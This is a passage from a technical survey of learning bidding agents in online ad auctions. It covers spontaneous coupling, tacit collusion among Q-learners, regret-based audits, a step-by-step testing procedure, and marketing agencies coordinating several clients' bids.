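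In a first-price auction, an agent that values the item at 1 and wins with a bid of 0.8 earns only 0.2, and it soon finds that a lower winning bid earns more. In the Vickrey auction it would pay its rival's bid of 0.3 whether it bid 0.35 or 0.8, so it has no reason to lower its bid, and the rival has to raise its own to 0.8 before it wins anything. When Banchio and Skrzypacz gave the agents an artificial push towards low bids, bids fell below the competitive level in the Vickrey auction too. This fits their account, though such a push would probably lower bids whatever the original cause.

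They then let first-price bidders see the lowest bid that would have won, as Google began to do when it moved its display-ad auctions to first-price in 2019. An agent that has raised its bid to 0.35 can now calculate that 0.3 would have earned it nothing, so it no longer tends to go back. Bids rose to about 0.9. Raising a bid further to 0.95 would gain nothing, because winning half the time at 0.9 and winning every time at 0.95 both earn 0.05 on average.

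Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that this could backfire if the agents also remembered past bids and used them to collude. The GSP simulations by Decarolis and colleagues support this warning, since revenue was lowest when agents both remembered their rivals' bids and updated every entry.

The Vickrey result also depends on the highest allowed bid, which is 0.95, slightly below each agent's value of 1. An agent that keeps losing to a bid of 0.95 can match it, win half the time and earn 0.025 per auction on average. A loser can therefore always do better by bidding more, and both agents bidding 0.95 is the only static Nash equilibrium. Banchio and Skrzypacz chose the bid grid for this reason. They list unequal values among the most interesting questions they leave open.

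### A bidder that always loses stops learning

When two bidders have values of 1 and 0.5, the low-value bidder can't profitably match its rival. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that the price then stays below 0.5 permanently if both agents use multiplicative weights and never bid above their values. After each auction, their agents calculate what every possible bid would have earned, so poor feedback doesn't explain the result. The proof below assumes that bids are multiples of 0.01.

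1. Bidding 0.5 is never worse for the low-value agent than bidding less, so the probability of that bid never falls. The agent has 51 possible bids and starts with equal weights, so it bids 0.5 at least once in 51 auctions on average.
2. Each time it does, the high-value agent would have done better with a bid of 0.51 than with any bid of 0.5 or less. Its weights on those low bids shrink geometrically. It therefore makes only a limited number of them, however long the auctions go on.
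3. Once the high-value agent always bids above 0.5, every bid the low-value agent could make earns zero. All its weights change by the same factor, and the probabilities of its bids stop changing.

The low-value agent therefore keeps choosing among all its bids forever, and the winner pays less than 0.5 on average. If the low-value agent had learned nothing, its bids would have averaged 0.25. The price in the simulations was 0.271, so learning moved it only about 8 percent of the way from random to truthful bidding. A slower learning rate shouldn't help much. The high-value agent would take longer to abandon its low bids, but each low bid would change its rival's weights by less.

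The high-value agent isn't truthful either. All bids from 0.51 to 1 win at the same price, so it spreads its bids evenly over that range. It still wins the item, and both agents have negligible regret. Kolumbus and Nisan got similar prices, between 0.256 and 0.270, with three other algorithms. The losing Q-learner in the one-position auction of Decarolis and colleagues had the same problem, bidding 0.65 on average instead of its value of 1.

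A first-price auction avoids this because the high-value agent pays its own bid and so keeps trying to win for less. Whenever that bid falls below 0.5, the low-value agent has a chance to win and relearns that higher bids are worthwhile. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if two mean-based agents settle into any stable pattern, the price ends up within about one bid step of the lower value. They conjecture that multiplicative-weights agents reach this price even without assuming that they settle.

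They also simulated a small GSP auction, with the same two values and two positions that bring 1 click and 0.5 clicks. The bids followed much the same pattern, and the high-value agent almost always took the top position. But low bids may cost the search engine less here than in the Vickrey auction. The low-value agent gets the bottom position free, which is worth 0.25 to it, so its bid at the competitive benchmark is only 0.25. Bids spread evenly from 0 to 0.5 would average exactly that. A tester would find that those bids fall far short of the agent's value but match the benchmark on average.

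### Misstating a value to one's own agent

An advertiser usually tells its bidding agent what a click is worth and leaves the bidding to the agent. Kolumbus and Nisan show that the advertiser has a reason to lie to the agent about that value, even if the auction is truthful.

Suppose an advertiser values the item at 0.4 and its rival values it at 0.5. If the advertiser tells its agent its true value, the agent loses almost every auction. If it claims a value of 1, the agent behaves like the high-value agent above and wins almost every auction at an average price of 0.27. The advertiser then earns an average of about 0.13 per win, and the item goes to the bidder that values it less.

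Exaggerating the value more works even better. At first, an agent with a declared value of 1 makes about half its bids at 0.5 or below, and each of those bids gives the rival a chance to learn. With a declared value of 2, only about a quarter of its initial bids fall in that range, so the rival learns even less and the price comes closer to 0.25.

The price is about half of what the losing side declares, so exaggerating is profitable only if the rival's declared value is somewhat less than twice the advertiser's true value. Above that, the agent would win at a price higher than the advertiser's true value. The rival earns nothing as long as it keeps losing, whatever value it declares. Kolumbus and Nisan therefore find many equilibria in what advertisers tell their agents, and no good way to predict which one will occur. Since the seller's revenue depends on the losing side's declaration,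 they can't predict that either.

In the first-price auction, the agents bring the price to the lower declared value, so their owners effectively face a Vickrey auction. None of the owners gains by declaring a false value, even though a first-price auction isn't truthful when bidders bid for themselves.

The advantage doesn't extend to first-price auctions with several positions, such as the one Overture ran. In simulations with two positions and two advertisers that both value a click at 1, the agents' bids climbed together to half that value, collapsed and started again, much like Overture's sawtooth. If one advertiser declares a very high value and the other declares 0.54, neither can gain by changing its declaration. Kolumbus and Nisan calculate that the seller then gets 11 percent of the total value, compared with 31 percent when both advertisers declare their true values.

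### How much exploration a loser needs

If the low-value agent stops learning once it always loses, letting it learn more beforehand might help. Feng and colleagues (2020) studied agents that all bid at random for a long initial phase. According to Kolumbus and Nisan, Feng and colleagues showed that regret-minimizing agents learn to bid truthfully in the Vickrey auction after such a phase.

A short calculation shows why the phase has to be long. Suppose the rival bids evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent's value is 0.5. Bidding $b$ instead of 0.5 then costs the agent an average of

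$$\frac{(0.5-b)^2}{2}$$

per auction. That is 0.031 for a bid of 0.25 but only 0.00125 for a bid of 0.45. After 1,000 auctions the truthful bid is ahead of 0.25 by about 31, and ahead of 0.45 by little more than 1. Once the rival always wins, these leads stay as they are, because every bid earns zero from then on. An agent that adds up its past profits keeps whatever it knew when it began to lose.

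A Q-learner wouldn't keep this knowledge, since new results gradually replace old ones in its table. After enough losses, all its entries would be close to zero, so even after a long training phase it would still need rivals that continue to experiment.

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) proves a general result for a broad class of learning algorithms that includes Q-learning and some forms of multiplicative weights. In any game where each player has a dominant strategy, an agent using one of these algorithms will learn its dominant strategy if it updates its estimates of all actions at the same speed and its rivals never stop trying any of their actions.

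Kolumbus and Nisan's agents meet the requirement on updating, but the high-value agent stops making low bids, so the two results don't contradict each other. The theorem also doesn't guarantee fast learning. If the rival made 1 percent of its bids at random, bidding 0.25 instead of 0.5 would cost only about 0.0003 per auction.

### Coupled learning

Updating all actions at the same speed matters because of an effect that Banchio and Mantegazza call spontaneous coupling, which they explain with an investment game. Two players have 2 dollars each, which they can keep or put into a shared pool that grows by a factor of 1.8 and is split equally. If both invest, each ends up with 3.6 dollars. If only one invests, that player ends up with 1.8 and the other with 3.8. If neither invests, both keep their 2 dollars. Keeping the money is a dominant strategy because it leaves a player with more whatever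 the other does.

Q-learners without memory still invest much of the time. While both are investing, one agent occasionally tries keeping the money, finds that it earns 3.8, and switches. The other agent's profit drops to 1.8, and it switches too. Both now earn 2. They quickly lower their estimates of the value of keeping the money, because they update those estimates in almost every round. They rarely try investing, so their estimates for it still reflect the time when both invested. Investing soon looks better to both, and they return to it at about the same time.

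The agents explore independently, but their errors match because they have experienced the same events. In a continuous-time version of the game, Banchio and Mantegazza show that the cycle can persist for players with identical starting estimates unless they act at random about two-thirds of the time, far more than in any normal experiment. If the agents could calculate what the other action would have earned, they would lower their estimate of investing as soon as their rival stopped, and the cycle would end. In the first-price auction, agents that saw the lowest bid that would have won similarly lowered their estimates of their old low bids.

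A simulation of keyword auctions shows that coupling can also reduce competition in a Vickrey auction. Two advertisers can each bid on their own brand name, their rival's brand name and a neutral keyword. Their values per click vary at random between 1 and 2, and the reserve price is 1. An ad gets 1 click on the advertiser's own brand name, 0.6 on the neutral keyword and 0.2 on the rival's brand name. The agents always bid truthfully and learn only which keywords to bid on. Entering all three auctions is a dominant strategy, and both agents learned to do so in more than half of the 50 runs. But in 18 runs, neither agent bid on the other's brand name.

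Splitting the market this way doubles each advertiser's profit, from 0.3 to 0.6 per round. Bidding on the rival's brand name too would raise an advertiser's profit by only 0.033 and reduce the rival's by 0.333. The small gain gives the agent a weak signal to learn from, and the agent loses much more when the rival does the same. The bids in this simulation are perfectly truthful, so recording which auctions the agents enter would help a tester detect the split.

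### The feedback a VCG ad auction would need

For ad auctions, Banchio and Mantegazza ask how little a search engine could reveal and still let every agent work out what its other bids would have earned. Their answer is a menu showing each advertiser what each position would have cost it. In a VCG auction with two positions, each advertiser needs only two numbers: the two winning bids if it lost, the top bid and the highest losing bid if it came second, or the two bids just below its own if it came first. With hundreds of advertisers, this reveals much less than publishing every bid, which they fear could make collusion easier.

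In the three-advertiser example, however, each advertiser has only two rivals, so there are only two numbers to reveal. The full-information agents of Decarolis and colleagues therefore had all the information in the menu. They also had memory, and under VCG they brought in much less revenue than agents that saw only their own rewards. Banchio and Mantegazza leave memory out of their model and expect that adding it would make collusion substantially more likely, so their recommendation may not suit agents that can store what they see.

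The menu may not help a losing advertiser much, even one without memory. If its rivals bid 3 and 2, the low-value advertiser learns that the second position would have cost it 4 in total for clicks worth 2, and the top position 13 for clicks worth 5. It can tell that it was right not to outbid them, but a bid of 0.2 would have earned it as much as its true value of 1, so it still has no reason to prefer bidding truthfully. This fits the GSP runs, where updating every bid made little difference to agents without memory.

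### Which settings drive the results

Rawat varied ten settings at once to see which matter most. In 1,024 runs of 100,000 auctions, two or four Q-learners competed for an item that all of them valued at 1. Revenue averaged 0.819 in the first-price auction and 0.813 in the Vickrey auction, a difference that chance could easily produce. Going from two bidders to four raised revenue by 21 percent of the average, the largest effect of any setting, while increasing the discount factor from 0 to 0.95 lowered it by 11 percent.

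More bidders can raise the price even if none of them learns to bid truthfully. One loser that bids at random between 0 and 1 bids 0.5 on average, but the highest bid from three such losers averages 0.75. The large effect of competition is therefore compatible with Kolumbus and Nisan's argument, and they expect the lost revenue to be smaller in auctions with many advertisers.

The lack of a difference between the two auctions is harder to reconcile with Banchio and Skrzypacz's prices of 0.95 and 0.24. Rawat's closest runs to their set-up have two patient bidders that update only the bid they made. Adding up the effects Rawat reports for these settings puts the first-price auction only about 0.02 behind.

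Differences in design probably help explain why the two studies' results differ. Half of Rawat's runs have a reserve price of 0.5, which rules out a price like 0.24. Rawat's agents also explore far more, because they start by bidding entirely at random. Banchio and Skrzypacz's agents bid at random only 2.5 percent of the time at first, though high starting estimates of each bid's payoff made them try many bids early on. Less exploration favours coupling, so the very low bids in first-price auctions may occur only when agents rarely experiment.

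Rawat's Vickrey price of 0.813 is also well below 0.95, and the bid grid may be the reason. Bids can go up to 1, the bidders' full value. Against a rival that bids 1, every possible bid earns zero, so a losing agent can't learn which bid is better, even though the bidders' values are equal. Repeating the Vickrey test with the highest bid set at the value, and again with it one step below, would help test this explanation.

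The effect of feedback also differed between the two studies. Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price agents bid much more when they could update every entry, but in Rawat's first-price auctions such agents brought in about 0.035 less revenue on average than agents that updated one entry at a time. Revealing the lowest winning bid therefore does not dependably raise revenue from Q-learners, even in the first-price auction, where Banchio and Skrzypacz tested it.

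In another set of runs, Rawat drew new values for every auction, so no bidder lost all the time and all of them kept learning. The equilibrium revenue Rawat derives for both auctions averages about 0.44 over these settings. Q-learners brought in 0.486 in the Vickrey auction, which is above equilibrium, and 0.432 in the first-price auction, which is slightly below. This supports the idea that fixed, unequal values cause much of the underbidding in simpler tests. Real advertisers' values probably change more than fixed values but less than values redrawn for every auction.

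Rawat also tested contextual bandits, which learn how the profit from each bid depends on the current situation but don't plan ahead. With these agents the first-price auction earned 19 or 9 percent less than the Vickrey auction, depending on the algorithm. With budget-pacing agents it earned 9 or 29 percent more.

In *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024) reproduced Banchio and Skrzypacz's low bids in first-price auctions but found that these could disappear when two Q-learners had different settings. They also disappeared when a Q-learner competed against another common algorithm, such as EXP3. The paper concludes that collusion is the exception among learning agents, both when values are fixed and when they vary. Since competing advertisers are unlikely to run identical software with identical settings, this weakens the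 case for expecting prices like 0.24 in practice. Losing agents may still stop learning, a problem that Kolumbus and Nisan found with several algorithms and that doesn't require the agents to change their bids together.

Some ad exchanges reported losing revenue after they switched to first-price auctions, and Bichler and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't involve collusion. Agencies that bid for advertisers often try to maximize the return on the money they spend, $(v-p)/p$ for an item worth $v$ bought at price $p$, instead of the profit $v-p$. Suppose a bidder values an item at 1 and its chance of winning equals its bid $b$. In a first-price auction, its expected profit is $b(1-b)$, which is highest at a bid of 0.5. Its expected return is $b(1-b)/b = 1-b$, which falls as it bids more. In a Vickrey auction, winning at any price below its value adds to its return, so it can still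 bid truthfully. Bichler and colleagues find that when competition is low, the Vickrey auction earns more from such bidders than the first-price auction does, even when they all play their equilibrium strategies.

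## Judging whether low bids are collusion

Revenue alone doesn't show why bids are low. When profit-seeking agents learn to bid in a GSP auction, a tester should consider four explanations. The agents may not have finished learning. They may have settled on one of the many static equilibria with low revenue. Losing agents may have no reason to bid higher, because they would earn the same. Or the agents may be colluding tacitly, because they have learned that if one raises its bid, the others respond in ways that reduce its profit.

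| Cause | Could an agent gain by changing its bid? | Bids without memory or foresight | After one agent's bid is forced up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished learning | Yes, even after rivals respond | Often still low | No consistent pattern |
| Low-revenue static equilibrium | No | Can stay low | Rivals have no need to respond |
| Idle bids by losers | No, many bids earn the same | Stay low | Loser's bid may drift |
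| Tacit collusion | Yes in one auction, no once rivals respond | Rise | Rivals respond and the agent loses overall |

Several of these can occur in the same run. Idle bids are often part of a static equilibrium, but counting them separately is useful because they can lower revenue even when no agent has a reason to bid low.

### A testing procedure

1. Check each agent's best response. Save the final strategies, which give an agent's bid in every situation, and hold the rivals' strategies fixed. The remaining agent then faces an ordinary planning problem, whose solution gives the true long-run value of every bid. Do this with the agent's own discount factor, and again counting only the current auction. An agent that could gain in the long run hasn't finished learning. If no agent could gain on either count, the bids are a static equilibrium. If an agent could gain now but would lose in the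 long run, its rivals' responses are holding its bid down.
2. Change the tie-breaking rule. Make the agents choose the lowest of several equally good bids, and then the highest. If revenue differs between the two runs, idle bids are affecting it.
3. Remove memory, and separately remove foresight by setting the discount factor to zero. If bids stay just as low, threats aren't needed to explain them. If bids rise, threats are a possible cause but not the only one.
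4. Run a forced-deviation test. Raise one agent's bid for a single round, let it return to its learned strategy, and record all bids and profits until they settle again.
5. Pair the agent with opponents it didn't train with.
6. Calculate regret from the bid logs. This is often the only option for a tester who can't rerun the agents.

In the forced-deviation test, the profits matter more than the shape of the response. If $\bar\pi$ is the agent's settled profit and $\pi_k$ its profit $k$ rounds after the change, the deviation is worth

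$$D = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \delta^k\,(\pi_k - \bar\pi).$$

Under collusion, an agent could raise its immediate payoff by changing its bid in some way, but doing so would lower its total payoff over time. If no change would raise its immediate payoff, no threat of retaliation was needed to keep the agent from deviating.

Removing foresight also speeds up learning. Calvano and colleagues estimate the relative weight of new information as roughly $\alpha(1-\delta)$. With the settings of the three-advertiser runs, this is 0.005 with foresight and 0.1 without it, so the agent reacts 20 times as strongly to each new profit. In their pricing experiment, the extra profit dropped from over 80 percent of the gap between competition and monopoly to 16 percent as the discount factor fell to 0.35. It then rose slightly as the discount factor fell further, probably because of faster learning. A tester can check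 for this effect by repeating the no-foresight run with a learning rate of 0.005 and enough extra rounds for the starting values to fade.

### The three-advertiser runs

With full information, the top two agents mostly settled on 1.8 and 1.2, while the low-value agent moved around between 0.2 and 1. These bids are a static equilibrium:

- The high-value agent earns 9 and could earn at most 5.6 in second position.
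- The middle-value agent averages 2.8 and would earn 1 by outbidding 1.8.
- The low-value agent would have to pay 1.2 per click for clicks worth 1.

Unfinished learning is therefore an unlikely explanation, especially as even the rarest table entries had received plenty of updates.

Revenue was 7.2, which is 2.8 below the competitive benchmark. When Decarolis and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, it rose to 8.57, and the 95 percent confidence intervals for the two figures are far apart (7.03 to 7.37 and 8.24 to 8.9). Removing memory had nearly the same effect. The average bids allow a rough division of the shortfall:

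| Source of the shortfall | Revenue lost |
|---|---|
| Low-value agent bids 0.6 on average instead of 1 | 0.8 |
| Middle-value agent bids 1.47 without foresight, instead of 1.6 | 0.65 |
| Middle-value agent bids 1.2 with foresight, instead of 1.47 | 1.35 |

The tie-breaking test confirms the 0.8, since revenue rose to 8 when the agents chose the highest of several equally good bids. Threats can't explain the 0.65 either, because it remains when the agents ignore the future. Only the remaining 1.35, a little less than half of the total, could result from collusion.

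Decarolis and colleagues also ran a forced-deviation test on these agents, raising the middle-value agent's bid from 1.2 to 1.6 for one round. The low-value agent raised its bid, which made the second position more expensive, and all bids returned to their earlier levels within two to five rounds.

There is a good case for calling this collusion. The extra fall in revenue requires both memory and foresight, as punishment does. If the low-value agent responds with bids that average 0.8 instead of 0.6 for two to five rounds, the middle-value agent loses between 1 and 3 percent of its discounted profit. The middle-value agent also seems to have learned to expect this. Bids of 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6 earn it the same in a single auction, but it still bid 1.2 when the agents had to choose the highest of equally good bids, so its table must have rated 1.2 strictly above the other two. Decarolis and colleagues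 show a similar pattern during learning. When one agent raised its bid, another followed right away in a run with foresight, but not in a run without it.

By raising its bid to 1.6, the middle-value agent could also make the high-value agent pay 2 more per round without paying more itself in that auction. Competition as Edelman and colleagues describe it would push the bid up to that level. An agent that bids less to keep future prices low is behaving as a tacit colluder would.

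The first argument against calling the low bids collusion is that they are already an equilibrium. Punishment is supposed to deter an agent from a profitable change in its bid, but the middle-value agent would gain nothing by raising its bid to 1.6, even if no other agent responded.

The low-value agent also has no apparent reason to enforce the low price, because it earns nothing at the settled bids and nothing while it is punishing. The high-value agent gains the most from the low price but does nothing to maintain it. Decarolis and colleagues explain that the low-value agent earns the same from every bid below the middle-value agent's, so it spreads its bids over a wider range when the middle-value agent consistently bids higher. They add that its response in the forced-deviation test came from a long history of learning, not a random draw. But even a learned response may be accidental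 if the agent had no reason to prefer it.

Suppose a simple fixed program replaced the low-value agent. The program bids at random below the last round's second-highest bid, and goes above that bid only if a click would then cost 1 or less. A farsighted middle-value agent would learn to bid 1.2 against this program too, because a higher bid would raise the price it pays in the next round. Its foresight would lower revenue without any collusion.

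The settled bids seem better described as a low-revenue static equilibrium that foresight helped the agents reach. They would count as collusion only if the definition covered any costly response, even one that doesn't deter a profitable deviation. Decarolis and colleagues removed foresight from all three agents at once, and a useful further test would be to remove it from one agent at a time. If only the low-value agent ignored the future and the middle-value agent still settled on 1.2, the low-value agent couldn't be raising its bid to influence later rounds.

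### Learned punishment in pricing

The forced-deviation test comes from the 2020 pricing experiment by Calvano and colleagues, where the evidence for punishment is stronger. Their agents settled on prices well above the static equilibrium, so an agent could raise its immediate profit by undercutting its rival. In a typical case, both agents had settled on 1.78, between the competitive price of about 1.47 and the monopoly price of about 1.92. After one was forced to cut its price, the other cut its own by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the first cut. Prices usually recovered within five to seven rounds. The deviating agent lost 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profit on average, and the deviation was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases.

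*Artificial Collusion* disputes this interpretation. In the 2022 working paper, den Boer and colleagues reduce the game to two prices so they can analyse the strategies directly. They show that non-collusive strategies can produce the same price pattern after a forced cut, and that many of the high prices don't come from collusive equilibria. They conclude that the algorithm gives no reason for alarm. In the published version, they make the milder objections mentioned earlier, that the agents learn to collude too slowly and are too alike. They add that such closely matched software suggests an explicit cartel agreement.

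Calvano and colleagues partly anticipated the objection about the price pattern. They considered whether prices might simply drift back to a resting point after any disturbance, but pointed out that after a small forced cut, both agents cut their prices further before recovering, which drift alone wouldn't explain. The profit calculation is better evidence than the shape of the price curve because it shows that the response reduced profit by more than undercutting raised it, whatever caused the response. Still, the two-price analysis suggests that collusive and mistaken outcomes can occur under the same settings, so testers should report how many individual runs pass each test as well as the average response.

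Other critics think that the agents are making mistakes. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, simulated algorithms that operate batteries and found that they quickly made decisions that looked collusive. They argue that poor exploration, rather than too much sophistication, could be the cause. Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov, in *Collusion by mistake*, show that some more sophisticated algorithms can exploit the seemingly collusive ones. If mistakes are the cause, better software might reduce the problem. The agents in Calvano and colleagues' 2020 pricing experiment were harder to exploit. Their average loss from not playing a best response was at most 1.2 percent at every combination of settings tried.

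Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, accept that some apparent collusion, which they call spurious, is a failure to learn. They compare two ways of exploring in a market where two firms sell the same product at a unit cost of 1 and customers will pay up to 2. The agents either experiment at random or start with estimates of what each price will earn that are far too high, so each price they try earns less than estimated and they move on to another.

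- Without memory, the randomly exploring agents almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Those with inflated starting values settled much higher, although they had no way to punish each other.
- With one round of memory, the agents with inflated starting values kept prices high even when they cared almost nothing about the future. The randomly exploring agents priced competitively when they were impatient. When they were patient enough, they reached over 80 percent of the monopoly profit.

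Agents that had explored randomly punished forced deviations, but agents did not do so in the cases where inflated starting values had produced high prices without memory or patience. This supports using the no-memory and no-foresight controls together with the forced-deviation test. The 2023 paper mainly answers Asker and colleagues, whose agents had inflated starting values, and it doesn't settle the argument with den Boer and colleagues.

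The paper also discusses an awkward finding by Epivent and Lambin that the agents from the 2020 experiment punish a rival for raising its price as well as for cutting it. Calvano and colleagues reply that this is still genuine collusion, since standard punishment strategies also react to any departure from the agreed price, but they admit it is puzzling. In a GSP test, forcing a bid down as well as up would show whether agents respond to both changes the same way. If they do, the response to a raise may be a general reaction to unfamiliar situations.

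Poor exploration is less likely to explain the low bids in the three-advertiser runs with full information. Those agents explored at random for millions of rounds and updated their value estimates for every possible bid, which the 2023 paper also recommends as a protection against spurious collusion.

### Unfamiliar opponents

Agents that have trained together may have learned to coordinate in ways that work only with each other. In the 2020 experiment, Calvano and colleagues gave trained agents new partners and turned off exploration. The agents' extra profit fell from 85 percent of the gap between competition and monopoly to about 20 percent, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time.

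*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* examines whether firms would choose such agents. The researchers trained 500 pairs of Q-learners in a pricing game and sorted the 1,000 strategies by how well they colluded with their partners and how well they withstood an opponent that tried to exploit them. Each firm then chose a type of trained strategy and a learning rate, and its agent played 10,000 rounds against an unfamiliar opponent. That is about three months if prices change every 15 minutes.

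When both firms had costs of 1, collusion could survive these choices. In one equilibrium the agents got about 70 percent of the way from competitive to monopoly profits, and in another about 50 percent. When one firm's cost was 0.8 and the other's was 1, collusion no longer persisted, because the cheaper firm did better with a less collusive strategy. Calvano and colleagues had found that agents got 76 percent of the way with even more unequal costs, but their agents used identical settings and had trained together. Advertisers normally have unequal values, so the newer result gives some reason to doubt that collusion would last among separately trained bidders. It comes from a pricing game, though, so the percentages may not carry over to GSP.

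The paper also finds no evidence that the pairs that trained together made credible threats, meaning threats that an agent would itself want to carry out. The 2020 experiment supports this. Agents played close to best responses at their settled prices, but their strategies were very rarely optimal in every situation that a deviation could lead to. A punishment that works in a forced-deviation test might therefore disappear if the punishing agent kept learning.

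Swapping agents between runs would be less informative in the three-advertiser example. The middle-value agent bid 1.2 in every run, and the other agents' bids varied only within ranges compatible with that bid. After a swap, the new group would probably still be at or near a static equilibrium, so continued low bids wouldn't be evidence of threats. The test is more useful when different runs settle on different prices for the top position.

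### Agents that avoid consistently worse bids

Nisan and Zerah use the term domination-avoiding for the broad class of agents that, as they proved, can't collude in the pricing game. After $t$ rounds, bid $a$ is empirically dominated if there is some other bid $a'$ such that $a$ did at least as well as $a'$ in no more than a small share $\theta$ of the rounds:

$$\bigl|\{s \le t : r_s(a) \ge r_s(a')\}\bigr| \le \theta t,$$

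where $r_s(a)$ is the profit that bid $a$ would have earned in round $s$. A domination-avoiding agent almost never chooses such a bid, for some small enough $\theta$.

In the pricing game, this is enough to bring prices down step by step. A very high price earns less than a somewhat lower one, whatever the rival charges, so both agents stop using it. Once the highest prices are gone, the next highest become consistently worse too. The same process removes prices that are too low, leaving only those within two grid steps of the competitive price. A Q-learner can avoid this process because its estimate of a price cut's value includes the low profits expected afterwards.

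The argument is much weaker in auctions because it requires strict differences in profit. In a Vickrey auction, a bidder that values the item at 1 and faces a rival bid of 2 earns nothing whether it bids 0.2 or 1. The definition counts a tie as doing at least as well, so the low bid is never dominated.

In the three-advertiser GSP example, the elimination process removes nothing if agents may use all 15 bids. If no agent may bid above its value, it removes only the bid of 0.2 for the high-value and middle-value agents. The collusive bids of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 all survive.

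The definition is still useful in GSP if we apply it to the agents' actual bids. If the agents stayed at those collusive bids, 0.8 would empirically dominate the middle-value agent's bid of 0.4, and that agent would have to stop bidding 0.4. As with regret-minimizing agents, any fixed bids that domination-avoiding agents settle on must be a static equilibrium. The earlier turn-taking scheme fails too. The middle-value agent bids 0.2 when its turn comes to stand aside, but bidding 0.6 would have earned it more than bidding 0.2 in every round of the cycle.

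But the definition also allows the static equilibrium with revenue of 5.4 and the settled bids that brought in 7.2. Domination-avoiding agents therefore don't guarantee competitive revenue, but they are a useful control for threats. If a tester replaces the Q-learners with such agents and the bids settle just as low, the low revenue doesn't depend on agents giving up immediate profit.

### Measuring regret from bid logs

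To calculate an agent's regret, a tester needs all the bids, the clicks for each position and the agent's value per click. A search engine has the bids and clicks, even if its advertisers don't.

Regret is zero at the settled bids of the three-advertiser runs, because no other fixed bid would have earned any agent more. A regret audit would therefore pass these runs, even though removing the agents' foresight raises revenue by 19 percent. The audit would flag the bids of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, where the middle-value agent's regret is high. High regret can mean collusion or unfinished learning, since both involve passing up immediate profit. The best-response check can distinguish the two if the agents' strategies are available.

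Low regret against the best fixed bid doesn't prove competition, as the first-price example from Kolumbus and Nisan showed. Nisan and Zerah prove that low-regret agents can sustain arbitrarily high prices in a version of the pricing game where customers always buy from one of the two firms. In their construction, both firms usually charge the same high price but occasionally both charge a far higher one, and these rare rounds supply half of each firm's profit. A firm that always charged a lower price would win more customers in the ordinary rounds but lose most of the profit from the rare ones, so no fixed price would earn either firm more.

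Internal regret, a stricter measure, is how much more the agent would have earned by replacing one particular bid with another every time it made that bid. In the first-price example, both bidders bid 0 in a quarter of the rounds. Either could have bid 0.01 in those rounds and earned 0.99 instead of an average of 0.5, so the internal regret was about 0.12 per round. Nisan and Zerah prove that agents whose internal regret goes to zero are always domination-avoiding, and so can't collude in the pricing game.

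In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang propose a regret-based audit for pricing algorithms. A regulator applies a statistical test to the data a seller's algorithm has collected, and the algorithm passes if its regret is low under a strict measure that considers replacing each price separately. The regulator doesn't need to see the code or prove that the sellers intended to collude. The main weakness of such an audit for GSP is that it would accept any static equilibrium, including one with very low revenue.

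An auditor of real ad auctions also has to estimate what a click is worth to each advertiser, and an error can hide collusion completely. At bids of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the middle-value agent has a regret of 3.4 if a click is worth 2 to it. If the auditor estimated the click's value at 0.8, the second position would seem to earn the agent 1.2 and the top position 1, so the auditor would calculate a regret of zero.

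## Several advertisers bidding through one agent

In the tests above, each advertiser is a separate bidder, but marketing agencies often bid for several advertisers that want the same keyword. *Bid Coordination in Sponsored Search Auctions* (Decarolis, Goldmanis and colleagues, 2023) examined 1,102 popular US keywords that agencies were bidding on in Google's auctions in January 2017. On 41 percent of them, at least two advertisers shared an agency or an agency network (a group of agencies under one owner).

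An agency sets all its clients' bids, so it can keep those bids low without any threats. If one agency bid for everybody in the three-advertiser example, it could submit 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 in every round. The low-value advertiser would break up this arrangement if it had a separate agent, but a client of the agency doesn't choose its own bid. Leaving the agency wouldn't help the low-value advertiser either, because the agency could still outbid it on behalf of the other two.

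### How an agency lowers prices

*Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions* (Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta, 2020) models an agency that maximizes its clients' combined profit. The other advertisers, the independents, bid truthfully under VCG, and under GSP they follow the recursion for the competitive benchmark, taking the agency's bids as given. The agency can't move money between clients, so each client must earn at least what it could get by leaving and bidding alone against the clients that stayed.

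This condition can stop the agency from sacrificing one client for another. In one of the paper's VCG examples, moving a client down a position would raise the agency's total profit from 650 to 655. But that client would then earn 145, and it could earn 150 by leaving the agency, so the agency has to keep it where it is.

The earlier five-advertiser auction, with values of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 and positions with 20, 10, 5 and 2 clicks, shows how the agency saves money. Suppose it bids for the advertisers with values of 5 and 3, and wants its bids to look competitive to the search engine. It then bids for the second client as if a click were worth only 2, the value of the next advertiser down. The recursion gives

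$$2 - \tfrac{5}{10}(2 - 1.6) = 1.8$$

instead of 2.3. The independent with a value of 4, which ranks between the two clients, now pays less for its position and has less reason to want the top one. Its own bid falls from 3.15 to

$$4 - \tfrac{10}{20}(4 - 1.8) = 2.9.$$

Revenue is $20 \times 2.9 + 10 \times 1.8 + 5 \times 1.6 + 2 \times 1 = 86$, compared with 96 without the agency. The independent and the agency's top client each save 5. The client whose bid the agency lowered pays the same as before, so the agency gains only because the independent responds.

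Under VCG, the agency doesn't need that response, because each payment depends on all the lower bids. When the agency lowers its second client's bid from 3 to just above 2, the two advertisers above that client each save 5 immediately, and revenue is again 86.

| Auction and bidding | Second to fifth bids | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| GSP, all independent | 3.15, 2.3, 1.6, 1 | 96 |
| GSP, agency hides its coordination | 2.9, 1.8, 1.6, 1 | 86 |
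| GSP, agency doesn't hide it | 2.8, 1.6, 1.6, 1 | 82 |
| VCG, all independent | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 96 |
| VCG, agency | 4, 2, 2, 1 | 86 |

An agency that doesn't care about looking competitive can bid lower under GSP, just above the next bid of 1.6. The independent advertiser again responds, and revenue falls to 82. Decarolis and colleagues prove that even if the agency has to keep the ads in the right order, GSP never raises more than VCG with the same agency. This is surprising because economists usually regard VCG as easy for colluding bidders to exploit. Without the ordering requirement, GSP can also put the ads in the wrong order.

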